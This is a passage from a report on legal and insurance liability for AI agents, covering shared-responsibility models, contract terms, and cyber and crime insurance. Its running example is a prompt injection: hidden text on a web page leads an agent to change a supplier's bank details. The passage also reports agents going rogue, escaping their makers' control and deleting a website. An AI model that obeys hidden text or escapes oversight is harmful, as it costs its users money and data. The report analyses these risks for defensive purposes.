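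An agent vendor would usually be the application developer in CoSAI's division of duties, which is therefore close to the one in the table above. CoSAI also makes the application developer responsible for limiting an agent's memory to what the task needs, while the customer decides which kinds of data the agent may keep.

The published models differ on who is responsible for prompt injection. Microsoft says that customers remain accountable for "mitigating prompt injection risks". For finished software, CoSAI makes the application developer responsible for the documents an AI system retrieves. If a web page counts as a retrieved document, CoSAI would hold the vendor responsible for the hidden text that deceived the accounting firm's agent, while Microsoft's wording would leave much of that responsibility with the firm. Microsoft's position is reasonable if it means that customers must limit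 what the agent can reach, but much less reasonable if it means that they must stop the model from obeying the hidden text.

CoSAI also shifts duties as an agent becomes more independent. The user or organization has primary accountability when a person starts every action. Primary accountability moves to the application developer when people approve the agent's plans or supervise its work. When people step in only for exceptions or review the work afterwards, the developer shares accountability with the provider of the agent platform. The organization still sets the limits within which the agent may act. This shift makes sense for an agent that works unsupervised, because the customer has fewer chances to catch its mistakes. However, a vendor might ask for needless approvals so that it can call the agent "human-initiated" and leave the customer accountable.

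Default settings are hard to classify under CoSAI's framework. For finished software, it assigns "application design" to the provider and "application configuration" to the customer, but a decision to ship an agent in logged-in mode is both design and configuration. The framework's rule of one accountable party would work better if it made the vendor accountable for the setting as delivered and the customer accountable for any change the customer makes.

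Some of CoSAI's suggestions would also overwhelm a small customer. Its sample plan for human intervention has an "incident commander" who can halt an agent within about 10 seconds of a safety violation. A bank might manage that, but the accounting firm would need the vendor to provide an automatic stop.

AWS has kept closer to the original cloud model. *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the guide to securing its platform for running agents, repeats the distinction between security "of" and "in" the cloud. That distinction is a fair starting point for customers that build their own agents and choose the tools and permissions, but it is less helpful for firms that buy a finished agent from someone who built it on AWS, since they are one step further from the platform. AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* adds four levels of agent independence, starting with agents that can only read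 information and make recommendations, and describes the security concerns at each.

Microsoft leaves more responsibility with the customer for Agent 365, its product for managing agents. According to SoftwareOne (2026), a software consultancy, the platform provides monitoring, policy enforcement and audit tools, and the customer configures them and "owns the outcomes of agent actions taken under human authority". SoftwareOne calls this division reasonable but warns customers not to treat it as settled.

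The phrase "under human authority" could itself cause a dispute. The accounting firm's employee authorized the agent to collect invoices, but nobody at the firm authorized it to change a supplier's bank details. Microsoft's supporters could reply that the firm gave the agent an account that could make that change. Customers should ask which meaning the vendor intends before they accept responsibility for "outcomes".

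### When a division of duties becomes binding

A shared responsibility model becomes a liability rule only if a contract or a court makes it one. CoSAI says its framework does not define the consequences of a failure and leaves liability to contracts, regulation and policy. CoSAI advises organizations to make sure their contracts cover remedies.

A contract could make the model binding by referring to it. Suppose the vendor's terms include a published list of duties that makes the accounting firm responsible for "all account configuration". The vendor could argue that the firm breached this duty by leaving logged-in mode on, and the firm might lose its £40,000 claim before any liability cap applied. The client's £15,000 claim would be unaffected.

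Without such a term, published models would not bind a court, but it could still treat one as evidence of what a careful company would do. The vendor would point to the customer's duty to manage access. The customer could respond that the vendor controlled the default, and that CoSAI says application developers should build safeguards against prompt injection.

Before signing, a customer can check whether the vendor supplies the tools needed for each duty the contract assigns to the customer. A duty to monitor the agent should come with usable logs, and a duty to control logins with a setting that an administrator can enforce. If the vendor will not provide the tool, the contract should leave the duty with the vendor.

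## Writing the contract: warranties, caps and indemnities

A contract for an AI agent divides duties and sets out what each side owes if something goes wrong. The main terms covering what each side owes are warranties, liability caps and indemnities. Warranties are promises about what the product is or does. Liability caps limit what one party must pay the other, and indemnities are promises to cover another party's losses or the claims against it. Most of the wording comes from ordinary software licenses, which have long promised buyers very little.

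### How software came to be sold "as is"

In the United States, a business that sells goods automatically makes some promises, called implied warranties, under Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state except Louisiana has adopted. Under the warranty of merchantability, goods must be fit for their ordinary purposes. A second warranty applies when the seller knows what the buyer needs the goods for and the buyer relies on the seller's judgment. An accounting firm might have this second warranty if it asked a salesperson for an agent that could safely handle supplier payments and bought the one the salesperson recommended.

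Article 2 also lets sellers remove both implied warranties. A conspicuous clause that mentions merchantability is enough, and a statement that the product comes "as is" usually works too. An express warranty, such as a specific claim that the agent always asks before changing bank details, is harder to take back. Courts have often applied Article 2 to packaged software, but an agent that runs on the vendor's computers looks more like a service, so its buyer may have no implied warranties under Article 2.

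Software buyers often saw the license only after paying. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer version of a telephone-listings database and resold the data online, although the license inside the box prohibited commercial use. A federal appeals court enforced the license. Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that a notice on the box mentioned the license, the software displayed it on screen, and a buyer who disliked the terms could return the product. He added that insurers and airlines sold policies and tickets in much the same way, and that no vendor could fit every term on a box. Courts could still reject a term that would be invalid in any other contract.

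*ProCD* was about how a customer could use a product, but courts later enforced limits on liability that reached customers in the same way. In *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000), a building contractor used Timberline's software to prepare a bid, and a bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline knew about the bug and had supplied a fix to some other customers. Washington's Supreme Court still enforced the license, which limited the contractor's recovery to what it had paid for the software.

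English courts have more power to reject such a limit. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business that contracts on its own standard terms can rely on a cap only if it is reasonable. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), faulty software led a council to overestimate how many people would pay a local tax, and the supplier, ICL, relied on a £100,000 cap. The courts found the cap unreasonable, partly because ICL was a large company with £50 million of insurance.

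The accounting firm could make a similar argument, but generally only if English law governs its contract. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, for example, make an Irish company the contracting party for British customers, so a British firm should check which country's law applies before relying on the 1977 Act.

### Two failed attempts at reform

The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA) would have written an approach like *ProCD*'s into state law. It began as a proposed addition to the Uniform Commercial Code, but the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors that helps maintain the Code, withdrew from the project. The commissioners who draft uniform state laws finished it alone in 1999. Consumer groups and libraries objected that it favoured vendors. Only Virginia and Maryland adopted it, several other states passed laws to shield their residents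 from it, and the commissioners stopped promoting it in 2003.

The ALI then took the opposite approach. Its *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts*, approved in 2009, proposed that anyone who supplies software for payment should warrant that it has no material hidden defects the supplier knows about, and should not be able to disclaim that warranty. Timberline would probably have breached it. Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, usually opponents, jointly objected that the proposal would create uncertainty. The Principles do not bind courts, which have rarely used them.

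Even if the warranty were law, it would rarely apply to a default setting. A setting described in the vendor's documentation is not hidden, and neither is the general risk of prompt injection, which OpenAI has acknowledged. The warranty would matter if the vendor learned that a particular prompt injection was defeating its agent in logged-in mode and kept selling the agent with that default without warning customers.

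### Whether vendors should be able to disclaim

Vendors can reasonably argue that they don't know what each customer has at stake. The same agent might sort recipes for one customer and have access to £250,000 of payments for another. If the vendor had to cover every loss in full, it would charge both customers for a risk that only one creates. Complex software always has some defects, so a promise of perfection would be false or very expensive. Unlimited liability could drive out small suppliers, including some with better products, while large customers can buy insurance or pay extra for a stronger promise.

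This argument assumes that customers notice the terms and can choose others. A vendor gains few customers by improving a term that hardly anyone reads. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the license. These were retail shoppers. A bank's lawyers certainly read more, but a firm with a dozen staff may not.

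Disclaimers also remove much of the vendor's reason to prevent losses, as in the earlier example with 10,000 customers. The vendor's ignorance of its customers' affairs is a good reason to limit how much it pays, but not to excuse it altogether for a setting it chose, documented and shipped to everyone.

### Delta v. CrowdStrike

The best-known current dispute over a software liability cap is between Delta Air Lines and the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, and it does not involve AI. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its Falcon software that crashed more than eight million Windows computers. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights and had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. Delta claims more than $500 million in out-of-pocket losses.

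Delta's 2022 contract with CrowdStrike capped liability and excluded indirect losses. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, expects the cap to limit any award to "the single-digit-millions of dollars". Even a $9 million award would cover less than 2 percent of Delta's claimed loss.

Delta's main hope of recovering more is to prove gross negligence. In Georgia, where Delta sued, this means failing to take even the slight care that an inattentive person of common sense would take. Georgia courts have generally refused to let a contract excuse gross negligence. In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta to try to prove it, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Delta alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. Ellerbe also cited a public admission by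 CrowdStrike's president that the company had done something "horribly wrong", according to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*.

At that stage, the judge had to assume Delta's allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent or that the cap will fail. CrowdStrike also disputes how much of the loss it caused. CrowdStrike and Microsoft have blamed Delta's slow recovery on its outdated systems and its refusal of help, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

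Delta says it had opted out of automatic updates and that CrowdStrike installed the update anyway. Ellerbe let Delta pursue a claim for computer trespass, which means using someone's computer without authority. An agent vendor that switched memory back on after a customer had turned it off might face a similar claim, and a dated record of the customer's choice would be valuable evidence.

CrowdStrike (2026) told investors in its report for the quarter to April 30, 2026 that it and Delta were still exchanging evidence in their case. Delta's contract gives it at least some kind of claim. Airline passengers, who had no contract with CrowdStrike, sued for negligence and public nuisance, but a federal court dismissed their case and an appeals court affirmed the dismissal on May 20, 2026. United Airlines claimed on its insurance, and seven insurers paid. United is suing an eighth for its $5 million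 share, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026).

### The 88 percent and 17 percent figures

Articles about AI contracts often repeat that 88 percent of AI vendors cap their liability and that only 17 percent warrant compliance. Both figures come from TermScout, a company that rates contracts. Mack, in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, compared a sample of AI contracts with ordinary contracts for online software:

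| Term | AI vendors | Online software generally |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Indemnifies customers against intellectual property claims | 33% | not given |

The figures date from about March 2025, when *Strategies for Negotiating AI Vendor Contracts* (Mack, 2025) also drew on TermScout's data. It does not give the number of AI contracts in the sample, so the small difference between 88 and 81 percent may be due to chance. The gap in documentation warranties is large enough to take more seriously. "Warrant compliance" is ambiguous because two separate rows both show 17 percent.

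The first figure has changed in retelling. In the legal newsletter *The Contract You Signed Before Your AI Agent Existed*, lawandkoffee writes that 88 percent of AI vendors cap their liability at the customer's *monthly* fee. Mack's article does not give that amount. According to TermScout's *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist*, most online software contracts set the cap at 12 months of fees.

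If the accounting firm pays £30 a month for each of its 12 staff, a cap of 12 months' fees is £4,320 and a cap of one month's fees is £360. Both are far below the firm's £40,000 loss.

### What AI vendors' terms provide

OpenAI's business agreement bases its liability cap on 12 months of payments, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an automated summary from a website that tracks companies' terms. The version dated December 1, 2025 was still in force in late May 2026, and ConductAtlas (2026) recorded only a change to its heading that month. In 2025, Google's and Microsoft's general cloud agreements did the same.

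Other terms come from more specialized documents. OpenAI's *Service Terms* include rules for people who build GPTs, which are customized versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* apply to merchants that send OpenAI their product listings, and cap liability at a fixed $1,000. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* summarizes the version that took effect in June 2025. The clearest example for memory is an addendum from the software company Predictive Index, quoted in PromptArmor's *How Vendors Deflect Liability for AI Risk*. The table applies these terms to the accounting firm's losses.

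| Type of term | Example | Effect for the accounting firm |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | CrowdStrike typically promises that its services work materially as its online help describes | Little help if the vendor documented the risky default |
| Cap | ConductAtlas: OpenAI pays no more than the past 12 months' fees | At most £4,320 towards the £40,000 |
| Beta features | ConductAtlas: OpenAI accepts no liability | Nothing, if the agent counts as a beta service |
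| Vendor's indemnity | ConductAtlas: Anthropic covers intellectual property claims | No cover for the client's stolen £15,000 |
| Customer's indemnity | OpenAI: merchants must defend and indemnify it | A similar clause could make the firm pay for its client's claim against the vendor |
| Connected services | OpenAI: the builder of a GPT must make sure that the services it connects follow OpenAI's terms | A new duty, if the firm builds its own GPT |
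| Memory | PromptArmor: Predictive Index disclaims liability if its AI reveals confidential information from a client's earlier prompts | No claim if stored client data leaks this way |

A warranty that the product matches its documentation is worth having, but it protects customers more from undocumented behavior than from risky behavior that is documented. If the vendor's documentation says that the agent starts in logged-in mode, an agent that does so doesn't breach the warranty. The warranty is more useful when the vendor also promises there that the agent asks before making a financial commitment. The firm could then argue that changing a supplier's bank details was such a commitment, and that the agent should have asked.

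The vendor's indemnity usually covers a different risk from the one agents create. Microsoft announced in 2023 that it would defend business customers of its Copilot assistants against copyright claims, and Google made similar promises about its training data and its models' output. Neither promise would cover money sent to a fraudster. Microsoft's promise required customers to keep using the product's built-in filters, and a similar condition would suit agents. A vendor could cover losses from its agent on condition that the customer kept the safe defaults.

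Where a contract places an exception can decide a case. In OpenAI's merchant terms, the exclusion of indirect losses has an exception for gross negligence, but the separate clause that sets the $1,000 cap does not. A merchant that proved gross negligence would avoid the exclusion but would still have to argue that the law overrides the cap. Customers should check that any exception for gross negligence also applies to the cap.

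In February 2026, the law firm Clifford Chance considered a case similar to the accounting firm's. In lawandkoffee's paraphrase, vendors typically disclaim responsibility when an agent wrongly authorizes a supplier payment, even if the customer configured the agent correctly. A customer could therefore meet every requirement of its shared responsibility model and still bear the loss.

### The bank's terms

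The firm also has a contract with its bank, which may refuse to cover the loss. JPMorgan Chase warned on October 13, 2026 that customers who give an agent their credentials will bear any losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French news report. The bank's position is fair, since it did not choose the agent and may be unable to tell the agent's actions from the customer's.

In logged-in mode, nobody has to give the agent a password. If a bank still treats using this mode as entrusting credentials to the agent, the vendor's default could remove the customer's protection without anyone at the customer making that decision. A firm should read its bank's terms before it gives an agent access to online banking. Other fraud protection may not apply either. Britain's mandatory reimbursement scheme for payment fraud covers consumers, small charities and businesses with fewer than ten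 staff, so it excludes the accounting firm, which has a dozen.

### Clauses for default settings

*AI Deliverables and Liability*, a September 2026 article by the law firm Morgan Lewis, covers vendors that use AI to produce work such as code or reports. It suggests dividing risk according to who controlled the conduct that caused the loss. The vendor would be liable for a security flaw in the code it delivered, and the customer for problems it caused by modifying the code without retesting it. Ordinary defects would fall under the general liability cap, with correction as the first remedy, while security and similar risks could have higher caps.

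The same division works well for settings, because a setting has a definite value on delivery and software can record every change. The clauses below apply this division to an agent. The amounts suit the accounting firm, and anyone else would need to adjust them.

1. The attached schedule lists every setting that affects what the agent can reach, what it remembers and what it can do without approval. It gives each setting's value at delivery and who can change it.
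2. The vendor will give 30 days' notice before it loosens a listed setting, adds a new one or changes who controls it. The customer's existing value stays in place until its administrator accepts the new one. The vendor may tighten a setting immediately to deal with a security problem.
3. The vendor is responsible for losses that result from a listed setting at its delivered value. Text that the agent finds while carrying out a task does not count as the customer's input.
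4. The customer is responsible for losses that result from a change its administrator made after seeing a clear warning. If the vendor has no record of the change and the warning, the parties will treat the setting as unchanged.
5. Recoverable losses include payments to the wrong recipient, the cost of restoring data and notifying people, and compensation that the customer owes its own clients.
6. For security failures, including losses under clause 3, the vendor will pay up to £250,000 or ten times the annual fees, whichever is greater. No cap applies to gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing.
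7. The vendor will keep records of the agent's actions, the text that led to them and all changes to settings for 12 months. It will provide them within five working days of a request.
8. The customer does not have to indemnify the vendor against claims that result from a listed setting at its delivered value.

The second sentence of clause 3 is there because Morgan Lewis would exclude claims that result from customer-supplied inputs. The exclusion is fair when a customer gives the vendor bad sales figures. But a vendor could argue that a web page the agent opened during the customer's task also counts as customer input, and the exclusion would then cover nearly every prompt injection.

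Clause 5 deals with the usual exclusion of indirect losses. The £40,000 is probably a direct loss, but the vendor could argue that the firm's liability to its client is indirect. Listing the losses in advance takes little effort and removes that argument.

### What each side will resist

The vendor will probably object most to the cap. If it has 10,000 customers like the accounting firm, each paying £4,320 a year, its annual revenue from them is £43.2m. A failure that cost each of them £250,000 would produce claims of £2.5 billion. A cap that looks modest in one contract can therefore bankrupt the vendor if all its customers claim at once. The parties could agree on a total limit for each incident, shared among affected customers in proportion to their losses. Customers would then receive less in the incidents that affect the most people, so they should also ask the vendor to carry insurance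 for such claims, as lawandkoffee recommends.

Anthropic's memory rules already give older and newer organizations different defaults. This suggests that vendors can keep old settings for some customers while moving everyone else to new ones, though they may also say they can't. Supporting an old feature indefinitely is a more serious burden, and the vendor could reasonably ask for the right to withdraw one after a longer notice period.

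Clause 3 will lead to arguments about what caused the loss, since the accounting firm paid the £40,000 without phoning the supplier. Morgan Lewis would exclude claims that result from a customer's failure to perform an agreed safeguard. A vendor could therefore ask for a list of safeguards, including phone checks on new bank details. The customer should accept only those it can perform, and should ask that a failure reduce its compensation instead of ending its claim.

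Customers may object to being responsible for a setting that an administrator changed in a hurry, while vendors will want clause 4 to cover ordinary employees too. Limiting the clause to administrators gives vendors a reason to let only administrators change the riskiest settings. The clause requires a clear warning because a vendor should not be able to rely on a click that it prompted with a bright "Connect your accounts" button.

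Logs can cause trouble for both sides. Vendors may worry about revealing how their safeguards work, and customers may worry about storing client data and employees' prompts for a year. Records that prove the vendor's default caused a loss might also show that an employee approved the payment without reading it. When an outsider sues both companies, each has a reason to produce evidence against the other. lawandkoffee suggests agreeing in advance on a joint defence, though that will be difficult if they disagree about who caused the harm.

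A vendor's published contract form is only its opening position. Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022) compared 880 vendors' forms and 117 customers' forms with 289 negotiated agreements, and concluded that both sides' forms differed from what companies agree to. Large customers can therefore expect vendors to change some terms.

### When the terms are not negotiable

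A firm that pays £4,320 a year will usually have to accept the vendor's terms as they are. It can still make its own version of the schedule by saving the contract, the help pages and screenshots of every setting on the day it starts using the agent. This takes perhaps an hour of staff time. After a loss, the firm could use these records to prove which settings the vendor shipped, even if the vendor has since rewritten its help pages.

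The firm can also ask precise questions in writing before it buys, such as "Does the agent get approval before changing a supplier's bank details?" A clear answer might count as an express promise. But many contracts contain an "entire agreement" clause, meant to exclude any promise made outside the document, so the firm should ask the vendor to put the answer in the order form and consider any refusal when deciding whether to buy.

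Someone at the firm should read the vendor's change notices. Anthropic emails customers when it updates its commercial terms, its usage policy and several other documents. Those emails don't cover changes to default settings, so the firm also needs to compare the live settings with its screenshots, perhaps once a month. The firm should keep client files away from any feature labelled "beta", since the vendor may accept no liability for it.

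A small firm can also limit its possible loss to roughly what the cap covers. If the agent's login can release no more than £4,000 a day, one day's fraud would fall within the £4,320 cap. The cap would still not cover several days of undetected fraud, and the firm would have to show that the vendor was liable. A payment limit also does not protect a client's tax file, so the firm has to keep that file out of the agent's reach by other means.

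Small customers may get better terms by negotiating as a group. An accountants' professional body could negotiate one set of terms for thousands of members, and a vendor would have more reason to listen to it than to any single member. A reseller that supplies many small firms could do the same. This would avoid much of the cost of separate negotiations, and the professional body could limit the better terms to members who had helped pay for the negotiation.

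## Insuring what the contract leaves uncovered

If the vendor's liability cap is £4,320, the accounting firm bears at least £35,680 of its £40,000 loss, plus any compensation it owes its client. Insurance may cover some of this, but only if what happened matches the policy's trigger, the kind of event that activates coverage. Insurers wrote most existing triggers with hackers, dishonest employees and careless professionals in mind.

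### Checking four policies

According to the insurer Chubb, many AI incidents will look like familiar claims for fraud, privacy breaches or negligent advice. A firm should therefore check one specific loss against every policy it holds, instead of searching each policy for the word "AI". The table does this for the hidden-text fraud and describes typical policies, since wordings vary.

| Policy | Usual trigger | Where an agent's act may fall outside | The accounting firm's losses |
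|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | A security event, such as unauthorized access to a computer system | The agent used logins it had permission to use | Costs of responding to the leaked tax file; the £40,000 only if the policy includes payment fraud |
| Professional liability | A client's claim that the firm did its work badly | The firm's own loss is not a client's claim | The client's £15,000 |
| General liability | Injury, property damage, or harms such as defamation | Lost money alone does not count | Probably neither |
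| Crime | Theft by an employee or fraud by an outsider | The agent is not an employee, and the firm authorized the payment | The £40,000, if the wording fits |

Coverage under the cyber policy is the hardest to predict. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that most cyber policies require a specific security event, and that an agent can cause a loss without one by using access the company deliberately gave it. Karthik Ramakrishnan, chief executive of the AI insurer Armilla, said the harder cases have no conventional attacker and possibly no unauthorized use of credentials.

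The accounting firm's case falls in between, because an attacker was involved but never logged in. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and they treat whether prompt injection counts as unauthorized access as an open question. The firm could argue that the fraudster took control of its payment system without permission. The insurer could reply that an employee started the task and the agent stayed within its permissions. Grigorev's accidental deletion of a working website would be harder to claim for, because there was no attack. Some cyber policies also cover "system failure", which can include outages without an attack, so a business worried about accidental deletion should look for that term.

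Courts have already heard disputes over whether crime policies cover losses from fraudulently changed bank details. In *Aqua Star v. Travelers* (2018), a fraudster's emails led an employee of a seafood importer to change a supplier's bank details, and the importer paid more than $700,000 into the wrong accounts. A US appeals court held that the policy did not cover the loss because it excluded losses from data entered by a "natural person" with authority to use the company's system. An AI agent is not a natural person, so the importer might have had a better claim if an agent had made the change. In *American Tooling Center v. Travelers*, decided the same year, another appeals court held that the same insurer had to cover the loss from a similar fraud.

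Many insurers now cover payments made under deception through a separate "social engineering" clause, often with a much lower limit. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that Cowbell, which insures small and medium-sized businesses, offered up to $250,000 for social engineering and up to $5 million for computer and funds transfer fraud. Under those limits, a company that lost $1 million could recover all of it as computer or funds transfer fraud, but only $250,000 as social engineering. Insurers also tend to write social engineering clauses for cases where the fraudster deceived an employee. At the accounting firm, the fraudster deceived the agent, and the employee then paid what looked like an ordinary invoice.

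Before it renews its policies, the firm can describe this fraud to its broker and ask:

- Does an instruction hidden in a web page count as unauthorized access?
- Is a payment "authorized" if an agent had changed the bank details?
- Does deceiving the agent count as deceiving an employee?
- Does any exclusion mention AI, and does it apply when AI played only a small part?

The broker's opinion may not bind the insurer, so the firm should ask the insurer to confirm the answers or amend the wording. The firm should also check the excess, the first part of each loss that the policyholder bears. If the crime and professional policies each have a £5,000 excess, the firm bears £10,000 of the combined £55,000 even if both insurers pay.

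### The exclusions for generative AI

Insurers call AI risks "silent AI" when a policy neither explicitly covers nor excludes them. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) compares this to "silent cyber" a decade ago, when insurers found they had unintentionally covered computer attacks under ordinary policies. One way to end the ambiguity is to exclude AI.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, writes standard forms that many American insurers use. In January 2026, it introduced three optional exclusions for general liability insurance. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's description of them:

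| Form | What it excludes if it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the separate cover for products and completed work |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation and some invasions of privacy. CG 35 08 matters most to companies that sell products.

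Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), form CG 35 08, defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, "with the ability to create content or responses". An agent built on a language model has that ability even when it only moves a file, so an insurer could apply the exclusion to actions as well as to text. American courts also often read the exclusion's phrase "arising out of" broadly.

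Even so, these forms would take little coverage away from the accounting firm, since general liability insurance rarely covers stolen money. They could matter for the leaked tax file, although many general liability policies already exclude data breaches. A company whose agent controls machinery, or writes to the public in its name, could lose much more coverage.

An exclusion written by the insurer W. R. Berkley is a bigger threat to office users. It is meant for professional, directors' and fiduciary policies, and it applies to almost any use of AI. If the accounting firm's professional policy included this exclusion, the firm could lose its cover for the client's £15,000.

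It's unclear how many insurers use the ISO forms. Joe Lam, who helped write them at Verisk, did not know in July 2026. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, citing The Information, reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from general liability policies, and that regulators approved more than 80 percent of such requests. Approval lets insurers use an exclusion but does not show how many policies contain one. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that some insurers may prefer to charge extra for AI risks, because broad exclusions make a policy harder to sell. Claims Journal reports that cyber insurers have mostly clarified their wording without adding exclusions.

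### Claims that insurers are preparing for

In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that insurers were preparing for claims worth millions of dollars over agents that had escaped their makers' control. Sina's short Chinese summary, *英媒称保险公司正准备应对因AI代理“失控”而引发的数百万美元索赔* (2026), mentions an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a startup. Insurers and their lawyers were examining whether they would have to pay if such incidents led to lawsuits. They also expected that people might sue executives such as OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, which could lead to claims under directors and officers insurance, a type of policy that covers managers' personal liability.

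These claims are still mostly hypothetical. The escapes that AI companies had disclosed by August caused no reported damage, according to Claims Journal. In December, Dru Corfield of the law firm SDV Fenchurch said the firm had not yet seen a coverage dispute of this kind (Hughes, 2026, *How rogue AI could trigger liability disputes for brokers*). Corfield still advised insurance brokers to check their policy wordings before claims emerge.

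A vendor's insurance matters to its customers because it may pay their claims. Even the largest companies' coverage has limits. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, and disclosed that insurance had not fully paid for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

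### Policies for agent failures

A few insurers now sell policies that expressly cover AI. Leung and colleagues list one from Armilla and another from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm that also certifies agents. Cowbell has added AI incidents to a broader cyber policy, Prime One.

| Policy | Highest limit | Scope or condition |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC's AI liability policy | $50 million | Depends on an audit against AIUC's own standard |
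| Armilla's AI liability policy | $25 million | Covers model errors and agent failures |
| Cowbell's Prime One | $10 million | Covers AI incidents alongside ordinary cyber losses |

In November 2026, Cowbell also launched a separate policy for small and medium-sized American businesses (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). According to Cowbell's *Press Releases*, it covers a business's own losses and claims by others when agents act without human approval, go rogue or independently produce harmful outputs. These triggers suit the hidden-text fraud better than one based on hacking. A buyer should still ask whether the policy pays if an employee clicked "approve" without reading the prompt, since the insurer might argue that the agent had human approval.

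Leung and colleagues, who worked from public materials, warn that these products' contracts may provide less cover than their product pages describe. It also matters who buys the policy. If the vendor buys liability insurance, the insurer usually pays only what the vendor legally owes, so a $50 million policy does not raise a £4,320 liability cap in the customer's contract.

### Premiums that reward safe defaults

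Cyber insurers have already pushed businesses towards a safer setting, multi-factor login. After ransomware claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, many insurers asked applicants whether they used it, and refused cover or charged more if they did not. Security agencies had recommended multi-factor login for years, but they could not deny insurance to businesses that went without it.

Insurers found it harder to check the answers. In 2022, Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had stated that it used multi-factor authentication for administrators' access. Travelers alleged that the company used it only for the firewall, and the company agreed to give up the policy. A condition like this can leave a business without cover if whoever fills in the form misunderstands the question.

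An insurer covering agents could ask whether the agent starts logged out, whether its memory is on and who approves payments. In the example with 10,000 customers, leaving the risky setting on costs each customer an expected $1,000 a year, and turning it off costs $300. If an insurer charged $1,000 less when the setting was off, a customer would save a net $700 by turning it off. If the vendor shipped the agent with the setting already off, the customer would get the discount without spending the $300, which would give it a reason to prefer that vendor. An insurer that covers thousands of the vendor's customers could also press the vendor for the safer default, which small customers cannot afford to do separately.

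Insurers have begun to assess AI agents. Cowbell looks at an agent's "observability, autonomy, and governance", which depend partly on its logs and approval settings. According to Fortune (2025), AIUC planned to combine a safety standard, audits and insurance, and compared its audits to independent car crash tests. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that the startup Harbor wants to monitor a company's agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk.

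But Leung and colleagues found no public sign that current insurance products price an agent's configuration directly. Leung and colleagues focus on what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can use an agent with all three to steal data, and the reliable defence is to remove one of them. The accounting firm's agent had all three in logged-in mode, while logged-out mode would have removed its access to most of the private data. Leung and colleagues argue that insurers should consider whether an agent has all three when deciding whom to cover and on what conditions.

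A discount for a safe setting also requires the setting to stay safe. If the vendor changes a default halfway through the year, the customer's answers on the form may no longer be true, and the policy's conditions determine whether that affects a claim. The monthly comparison of live settings with old screenshots would also help catch such a change. If an answer was wrong at the outset, but not deliberately or recklessly, the UK's Insurance Act 2015 usually lets an insurer that would have charged more reduce the claim in proportion. If the accounting firm paid £1,000 for a policy that should have cost £2,000, it would receive £20,000 for its £40,000 loss, before any excess.

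### Why the price may be wrong

Insurers normally set premiums from past claims, but AI agents have produced few. Leung and colleagues found no published loss record for any product in their sample that expressly covers AI. Their companion study of 3,054 public AI incidents found little relation between what the products covered and what had happened. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual decline of a model's accuracy, but none of the incidents were caused by it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem.

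More data will help only if it stays relevant, because last year's claims reflect last year's models and defaults. Li, an actuary, adds in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that an agent's audit trail can be thin and its behaviour can differ from one run to the next, which makes it hard to learn from a loss.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 report from AIUC with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimates that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to agents may be in conventional policies that do not mention them. AIUC sells an alternative to those policies, and some in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. The estimate is still consistent with the gaps in policy wording that Claims Journal described.

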